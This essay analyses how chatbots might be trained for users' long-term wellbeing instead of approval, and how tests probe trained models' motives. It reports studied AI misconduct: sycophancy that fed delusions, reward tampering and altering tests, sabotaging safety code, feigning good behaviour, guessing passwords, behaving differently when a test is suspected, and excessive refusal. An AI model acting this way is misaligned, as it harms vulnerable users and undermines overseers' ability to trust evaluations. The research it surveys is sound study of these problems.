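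How far ahead the rater sees also matters. Suppose each day counts γ times as much as the day before. Liang and colleagues prove that whatever happens after day N can shift a comparison by at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference. If γ is 0.99, this limit is 92 per cent after a week, 54 per cent after 60 days and 3 per cent after a year. These are worst cases, but they mean that seeing only the first few days guarantees little. The bound also doesn't account for possible errors in what a simulator shows the rater.

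### When the simulated future is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a world model's mistakes do less damage than a rater's because the chatbot cannot encourage them. When they used the chatbot's own small model to simulate outcomes, purchases still averaged 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger one. But whether a television has 8K resolution is listed in a product table, and there is no such table for how a particular patient will do without her tablets.

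Suppose a rater prefers the careful answer whenever the simulated patient suffers withdrawal, and the cheerful answer, "You've got this!", whenever she doesn't. If 60 per cent of such patients suffer withdrawal and the simulator reproduces that rate, the careful answer wins 60 per cent of comparisons. Training at β = 1 then cuts cheerful answers from 30 to 22 per cent. If the simulator shows withdrawal in only 20 per cent of cases, the same training raises them to 63 per cent. The chatbot learns the simulator's error without manipulating anyone, and more feedback of the same kind would reinforce that error.

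A language model's simulation may also add little to what the model had already learned. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) reports this for agents that simulate the result of each action before choosing one. Such a restatement can still help a rater who hadn't thought about withdrawal, but it can't correct the model's errors about withdrawal.

Simulated users can differ from real people in ways that affect training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant against different simulated users and tested them with 283 real people. The copy trained against a model told to play a user earned more reward in training, but people preferred it to the original assistant only 51 per cent of the time. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, the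 figure was 58 per cent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulated users too cooperative and too generous with praise. A simulated patient with the same biases would probably recover too easily and praise the chatbot too much.

### Asking real people again

Asking real users again later avoids the need for a simulator. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot's answer, then to rate it again when a related email suggested they might have acted on it. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 conversations, falling in 32 of them. One participant relied on ChatGPT when telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned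 from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

This evidence is very weak. Of the five measures, only trust changed significantly, and only just (p = 0.045). More than two thirds of the captured conversations were about homework, and nobody trained a model on the second ratings. Still, the ratings mostly moved as one would expect if people rate the chatbot too highly at first.

A model can influence approval even when it is collected later. Simulated hindsight is hard to manipulate because the world model never receives the conversation, but the hindsight may be false. A real follow-up reports what happened, but the patient has seen the conversation, and if she talks to the same assistant every day until the survey arrives, it has weeks to persuade her that things went well.

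Feedback can also mislead when people who fare badly are less likely to reply. If 40 per cent of patients relapse after cheerful advice, and 20 per cent of those who relapse answer the survey compared with 60 per cent of the rest, the survey will show a relapse rate of about 18 per cent.

### Rewarding measured outcomes

Developers could instead reward effects on people, such as changes in mood or progress towards a goal. Approval can be a poor guide to these effects. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that their wellbeing did not improve.

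Some outcomes can be measured within weeks. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) followed people for seven days after one session with a chatbot. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), users' willingness to recommend a goal-setting chatbot was 0.86 standard deviations above the control group's at first and 0.32 above it two weeks later. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, the wellness app that never tried to stop users from leaving. After six weeks, users' positive feelings were 0.33 standard deviations higher than the control group's, and their negative feelings were no different.

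Such trials would miss other effects. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose with AI while their expertise slowly declined. A survey in the first month would have recorded the productivity gain but not the loss of expertise. Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI assistants became less lonely, an effect that no comparison between two assistants could detect.

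Attributing a change in wellbeing to particular replies is harder. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to detect a difference of d standard deviations. Flourish's effect of 0.33 would require about 150 people per group. If a change in how an assistant discusses medicines shifted general wellbeing by 0.02, detecting it would require 40,000 per group. A large AI company has enough users to choose between two finished models this way, but the result would arrive weeks later and wouldn't identify which of the hundreds of replies each person received had helped.

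Anderson and colleagues suggest training another model to forecast the eventual outcome from a partial conversation, and rewarding the assistant for each change in the forecast. Suppose the forecast for the patient rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the assistant warns her. The assistant immediately receives a reward of 0.3. If the real outcome six weeks later is 0.6, the assistant then receives 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2. The total reward is 0.1, the real outcome minus the opening forecast, so a reply that raises the forecast without improving the outcome adds nothing to the total. This protection depends on collecting the real outcome. Without it, the assistant can learn to exploit the forecaster's errors, as it can with any other reward model.

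No published trial seems to have trained a language model on delayed surveys or measures of welfare. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes existing reinforcement learning for language models as using only immediate preferences, and proposes using longer-term measures as rewards or limits. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it didn't say it used those measures as rewards. Its researchers have since rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements beyond the areas they trained on, but the benchmarks measured the model's behaviour, not how users fared. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) calls following up with people after they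 receive guidance a promising approach, which suggests the company had not yet done it.

### Raters who know more, or want less

Independent raters have less reason than users to reward agreement, and clinicians also know what sudden withdrawal does, but neither learn what happened afterwards.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the largest published use of expert raters. Clinicians helped the company improve GPT-5's handling of mental health by writing ideal responses, rating models' answers or advising on the approach. They compared more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also used their ratings as rewards. The two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't be credited to the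 clinicians alone.

The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a response was desirable. If every case had a right answer and the clinicians made mistakes independently, agreement of 74 per cent would mean each was right about 85 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement may instead be about what is good for a patient, and averaging more clinicians' verdicts wouldn't resolve that.

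Anthropic says it combines people's preferences with data based on its own view of Claude's character to define appropriate answers about suicide and self-harm, and in-house experts advise on both. But it also found people telling Claude that they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. The answer "ask your doctor" may satisfy a clinician but leave these people without help. Anthropic accordingly asks for tests of excessive refusal as well as excessive compliance in its grants for wellbeing research.

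### Asking what is wrong with an answer

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Quan Cheng (2026) proposes asking raters what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. Choosing the better answer means weighing accuracy, tone, length and much else at once, and raters easily mistake agreement with the user for quality. A rater asked to find faults can point to a false statement or a contradiction, which someone else can check. Cheng argues that such faults are separate and finite in number, so prohibiting each one narrows the range of possible answers until nearly all that remain are acceptable.

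Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers to the patient are careful, 30 per cent cheerful and 10 per cent evasive, and raters mark only the cheerful ones as unacceptable. Removing those leaves 86 per cent careful and 14 per cent evasive. In principle, training then changes nothing further, because it doesn't reward one acceptable answer over another. The attraction is that raters' slight liking for warmth never becomes a reward, so it can't grow into flattery. But the evasive answers also become more common, and a model that began mostly evasive would stay that way. Cheng concedes that helpfulness and tone may be hard to define by prohibitions.

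Cheng's evidence comes from other people's experiments. The clearest is a 2025 study in which penalising wrong reasoning, without rewarding correct reasoning, matched standard methods on mathematics. A program can identify wrong answers in mathematics, so this is little evidence about advice. Cheng also cites Constitutional AI, but its judge, too, chose the better of two answers. He also cites KTO, which Williams and colleagues used to teach a model to encourage gambling and drug use, using both thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

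So it still matters who rates the responses. OpenAI wrote of the GPT-4o update that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong" (quoted in Willison, 2025). But when the woman gives a thumbs-down to a warning about withdrawal, she does it because she didn't want to hear the warning.

### Whose view of her welfare?

All this assumes that someone other than the user, or the user at some other time, can judge her welfare better than she can now. She may have good reasons to disagree. Perhaps the tablets dull her feelings, and she would accept some risk of relapse to feel more. A clinician who scores answers by relapse rates would count her preference as an error. She also has to live with the result, and making the decision herself may matter to her even if it turns out badly. An AI company that rewards one idea of a good life would press that idea on millions of people, few of whom chose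 it.

Anthropic has already encountered a mild form of the problem. It trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. When the company had both models continue older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Haiku corrected course 37 per cent of the time and Opus 10 per cent. Presumably some of the pushback users disliked was needed and some was excessive, but their dislike alone doesn't show which was which.

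The objection is strongest when raters judge what people should want, and much weaker when they judge whether an answer is true. Telling the woman that stopping suddenly can cause dizziness and low mood still leaves the decision to her, whereas telling her "Nobody knows your body better than you do" leaves her to decide without information she needs. Developers could therefore ask clinicians whether an answer gets the risks right, and later ask her whether it helped her do what she wanted.

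Anderson and colleagues also propose an optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing, in which users choose whether the assistant carries out their requests, thinks alongside them or challenges them. The assistant would have to explain its objections in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or switch it off. They acknowledge that defaults and labels would still influence what people choose. The people who most need challenging may also be the least likely to ask for it. A woman who chose to be challenged when she was well and thinking ahead may switch the mode off on the day she decides to stop taking her tablets.

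## What do tests reveal about the motives of trained models?

Developers have to test the finished model to learn what the training did, no matter how they collect their rewards. Usually they give it difficult conversations and grade its replies. Good replies could come from care, approval-seeking or habit, so researchers also look inside the model.

### Scores from the developers

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, in about 4,100 sessions. In each, another Claude model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour, using situations from a largely handwritten list. A judge model scored the sessions on several dozen traits. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier Claude models, but it was also less warm than Mythos 5 and more inclined to discourage, dismiss or moralise. Some of the drop in sycophancy may reflect a cooler manner rather than more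 concern for users.

On suicide and self-harm, the model responded safely to single risky messages 99.3 per cent of the time, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60 per cent (plus or minus 14 points) of longer conversations with a simulated user. This gap could arise even if its judgment stayed the same as the conversations went on. A model that handles each reply well 95 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, will get through ten replies without a mistake about 60 per cent of the time.

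With the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website, the figure rose to 94 per cent. Even a caring model could need some of these instructions, because they supply clinical knowledge. One advises against suggesting physical discomfort as a substitute for self-harm, a practice that clinicians dispute. A caring person without clinical training could easily make that mistake. The improvement is therefore equally consistent with a caring model that learned something and an obedient one that followed instructions.

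Anthropic also reported that month that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 on mental health. OpenAI reported significant gains for GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations about self-harm and violence where no single message reveals the danger.

### Replaying conversations that went wrong

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers outside the companies, tested models on transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to their use of chatbots. The researchers cut the transcripts into stretches of up to 20 messages and gave each model everything up to one of the user's messages. The model wrote the next reply, and a judge model checked it for one of 16 behaviours. The next message then came from the original transcript, so every model faced the same conversations but never saw how the user would have reacted to its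 own replies.

The table shows how often replies displayed three kinds of behaviour. Harm here means self-harm or violence.

| Who wrote the replies | Sycophancy | Delusional content | Discouraging harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 62.2% | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 21% | 32.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21% | 15.6% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.9% | 12.8% | 5.0% |

The small Qwen model flattered people less than any other model in the study, yet it hardly ever discouraged harm. GPT-5.4 flattered about as often as GPT-4 Turbo but discouraged harm nearly five times as often. A low sycophancy score is therefore poor evidence of care, because care also requires acting when a person is in danger.

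The researchers picked parts of conversations that showed the behaviour they were studying, which makes the original chatbots look worse than they should. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but when it answered the same messages again, its rate of delusional content was 50.3 per cent. The second time, it may also have lacked the instructions and memory it had in the original conversations.

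Newer and larger models sometimes did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content more often than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed personal or romantic attachment about twice as often as Claude Haiku 4.5. The study is small, its judge agreed with human labels 77.9 per cent of the time, and the models it tested predate GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1.

A single reply can also be partly helpful and partly harmful. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), human raters read conversations between chatbots and simulated users with delusions. One rater noticed GPT-5 redirecting a user and reinforcing the delusion in the same sentence, apparently still trying to please the user by borrowing their vocabulary.

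### When the model suspects a test

All these results are weaker evidence of care if the model recognises that it is being tested, because an approval-seeker would then behave well too. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, suggests that this is common. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for cases where it treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored above the threshold for this in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In a post on the forum LessWrong that collects these figures, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's wording leaves the true rate unclear and that the company hardly estimates how the awareness changes behaviour.

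How far a test understates flattery depends on what share of the test conversations the model recognises. Suppose a test finds flattery in 2 per cent of replies, and the model never flatters when it suspects a test. If it recognises 43 per cent of the test conversations, it flatters in 3.5 per cent of the rest (2/0.57), which is still low. If it recognises 95 per cent, it flatters in 40 per cent of the rest. Conversations designed to tempt a model into flattery may be the easiest to recognise.

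Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In some transcripts, Mythos 5.1 complied even though it appeared to believe that its surroundings were fake and that someone was testing whether it would refuse. Bad behaviour in an unconvincing test may be weak evidence of what the model would do to a real person.

Researchers can measure how much a model's behavior depends on recognizing a test by suppressing its internal representation of being tested and running the test again. Anthropic has done this with tests of deception and sycophancy. If the model flatters much more under suppression, it was probably behaving well because it recognized the test. If not, its good behavior could come from either habit or care.

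Researchers can also read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how graders will score, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" for acting on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test. But OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The absence of metagaming from a model's written reasoning is therefore becoming weaker evidence that the model isn't doing it.

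At the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its long coding tasks, even though the prompts didn't mention one. In environments meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was about 5 per cent by the end of training. In training for coding and other abilities, Anthropic found that the rates stayed roughly constant after accounting for task type and length. So this stage of training doesn't seem to have created the habit, though a model could come to care more about graders without mentioning them more often.

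### Looking for flattery inside the model

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, found a way to measure a trait such as sycophancy from a model's internal activity. At each layer of a network, that activity is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, instructed it to be the opposite, and had it answer the same questions both ways. They kept the answers in which a judge confirmed the intended behaviour and calculated

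sycophancy vector = average activity in sycophantic answers − average activity in the other answers

Adding this vector to the model's activity made its answers more sycophantic and subtracting it made them less so, which means the vector influences the behaviour and isn't just correlated with it.

The vector can also help predict how training data will change a model. Chen and colleagues measured how far the answers in a dataset lay along the vector, then subtracted the same measure for the answers the model would have given on its own. The larger the difference, the more sycophantic the model tended to become after training on the dataset. For example, if a model would normally warn the woman about withdrawal, a dataset full of replies like "You've got this!" should score high. In a large collection of real chats, some of the high-scoring examples were requests for romantic or sexual roleplay,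 which a developer searching for flattery might not think to check.

Across many small training runs, how far a model shifted along a trait's vector correlated with how much its behaviour changed, with coefficients from 0.76 to 0.97. The two models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and they learned from example answers instead of rewards. The method also can't distinguish between motives, because a model that wants approval, one with a habit of agreeing and one that obeys an instruction to flatter could all shift along the same vector.

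*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found distinct internal directions for agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true one, and excessive praise. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each with little effect on the others, and the pattern was similar across several families of models. This is some evidence against a single wish to please behind all flattery, since its different forms might then share one direction.

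This is good news for developers who want to reduce agreement with false claims without making a model contrary, which Fein and colleagues could not do cleanly in reward models. It also counts against the idea that a single approval-seeking mechanism controls all flattery. But it doesn't rule out a common motive. A courtier who wants the king's favour may use separate skills to agree with him and to compliment him, and an experimenter could block one skill without changing the courtier's desire for favour.

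Anthropic has also trained a system to translate internal activity into sentences. An investigator model used these translations to look for places where Mythos 5.1's internal state differed from what it wrote. In some cases, its internal state seemed to mark a caveat as important, but its answer left the caveat out. In others, its internal state seemed to include a representation of a hidden grader, recognition that it had made something up, or a judgment that what it was doing was wrong. Sometimes the model appeared to have chosen a harmful action before it wrote out its reasoning about whether to take it.

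If such a readout showed that a model had thought of withdrawal before telling the woman "You've got this!", ignorance wouldn't explain the missing warning. It would still be unclear whether the model left it out to please her, to satisfy a grader or because it thought she needed encouragement. Anthropic mostly examined transcripts from an early version that had already been flagged by its monitors, so the cases show what can happen but not how often. The translations may also be wrong.

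### How far does approval-seeking spread?

A mere habit of flattering people should stay close to the situations that rewarded it, but a more general motive to do whatever scores well might appear in tasks that look nothing like flattery. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) looked for such a motive in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a language model on a series of tasks with faulty rewards. Early tasks rewarded agreeing with a user's politics and flattering a user's work, while later ones rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Finally, they gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had not had in any earlier task.

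The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts. In 7 of those, it also altered the tests that could have revealed the change. A version trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 attempts. Retraining the model not to exploit the earlier tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

The faulty rewards taught the model something that carried over from one kind of cheating to another, but the effect was tiny. The model tampered with its reward in about 0.14 per cent of attempts, after a sequence of tasks arranged to lead up to this. Flattery was only the first step in that sequence, so the result doesn't mean that rewarding flattery alone would teach a model to rewrite its reward.

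Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect. The researchers gave a pre-trained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where the cheats worked. One cheat made a program exit with a signal of success before the tests could fail. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be well behaved.

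Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made the model behave well in chat tests, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Testing it only on conversations like the woman's would not have revealed this, because the model might answer her carefully and then behave quite differently when sorting her correspondence.

The most informative result about motives came from changing one line of the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The rewarded acts were nearly the same, so they can't by themselves explain the difference. Cheating against the developers' wishes probably taught the model to be the sort of character who betrays people, while permitted cheating did not. This agrees with the earlier finding that training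 on insecure code made a model misbehave more widely only when nobody had asked for insecure code.

By the same reasoning, rewarding flattery might do more damage if the model treats it as a betrayal of the user than as a service the user asked for. Neither experiment tested this, and both used conditions that made cheating easy to learn.

Cheating also spread, less dramatically, while Anthropic was training Mythos 5.1. Some tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and it earned reward by guessing common passwords. In a new set of tasks without this flaw, it tried to guess or find credentials every time, and in about a fifth of attempts it did something more serious. Earlier Claude models also guessed every time, so this training run can't be the sole cause. Anthropic then found that about half of its computer-use environments either rewarded cheating or left an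 easy way to cheat, and withdrew those from future runs. But in the wider audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than Mythos 5, which suggests that learning one kind of cheat need not make a model behave worse in general.

### Do chatbots that feed delusions know better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AI-Induced Psychosis* (August 2025), a page in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that chatbots' recorded behaviour is already enough to doubt that they care about people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT readily say that it is wrong to encourage a person's delusions, and can explain how to avoid it. Yet they told vulnerable users that they were geniuses or had a sacred mission, and kept doing so for months while their developers tried to stop them. One woman had been managing her schizophrenia until ChatGPT convinced her that she had been misdiagnosed and should stop her medication.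 Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a model can know what is good for people without being moved to do it, and that this was true of these models.

They compare the chatbot to a man called John, who says that flattering people on the verge of psychosis is harmful and then does it to his own friends. They argue that nobody should give John great power, whatever his reasons and however helpful he is to everyone else, even if his friends were already vulnerable.

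One reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves raise in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, is that the chatbot's judgment fails in long conversations. There is good evidence that length matters. When Moore and colleagues added 350 more messages from the original conversation before a test, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, a man escaped his delusion partly because a second chatbot, in a new conversation, identified the first one's claims as baseless. Reporters later led the second chatbot into similar delusions.

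Part of the cause may be that models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, which Anthropic compares to steering a moving ship. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that false beliefs grew over long conversations as the user and chatbot influenced each other. Some chatbot tactics may also have kept people talking. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations with these tactics were twice as long as those without them, although longer conversations may simply have given chatbots more chances to use them.

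Moore and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of conversation length from the influence of the chatbot's earlier replies. For each additional 100 messages, delusional content still rose by about four percentage points and discouragement of harm fell by about four, but sycophancy didn't measurably change. If long conversations mainly made the model keener to please, sycophancy should probably have risen too, so the result is modest evidence that the model's judgment was failing instead.

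But more reasoning reduced GPT-5.4's delusional content by only 2.6 points, which could be chance. If the model had merely lost track of what it knew, time to think should have helped more. In one conversation, a large Qwen model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, then got around this rule by deciding that within the story it was "alive" through the user's love.

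People also act against their stated beliefs. A man may believe it is wrong to buy a drink for an alcoholic friend, give in when the friend begs, and still care about him. So the gap between a model's words and its conduct doesn't establish that it has no care at all. Its care may be outweighed by a wish to please or the momentum of the conversation. Flattering someone who seems to want it is also a human failing, which weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that these episodes reveal alien drives. Their point about power still holds, though, because John is human too. If a system's care gave way whenever a user pushed hard enough, it would do little to protect the people who depended on that system.

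The last reply is that later models improved. GPT-5.4 produces far less delusional content than GPT-4o did. Anthropic also had newer models continue real conversations about suicide and self-harm that older Claude models had started and sometimes handled badly. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 4.1. So language models do not inevitably give in during long conversations.

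Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that companies would probably learn to suppress this symptom, and that other strange behaviour would then appear because the cause remained. Some results fit that prediction. Mythos 5.1 suggested contested substitutes for self-harm less often than Mythos 5, but it sometimes implied that self-harm was an effective way to cope. GPT-5.4's progress fits less well, because the model both fed delusions less and discouraged harm more, a broader change than removing one embarrassing phrase. But the prediction is hard to refute, since almost any model will have some new fault. The evidence against it would be stronger if models kept protecting people in long conversations unlike any in their training, and showed no internal sign of suspecting a test.
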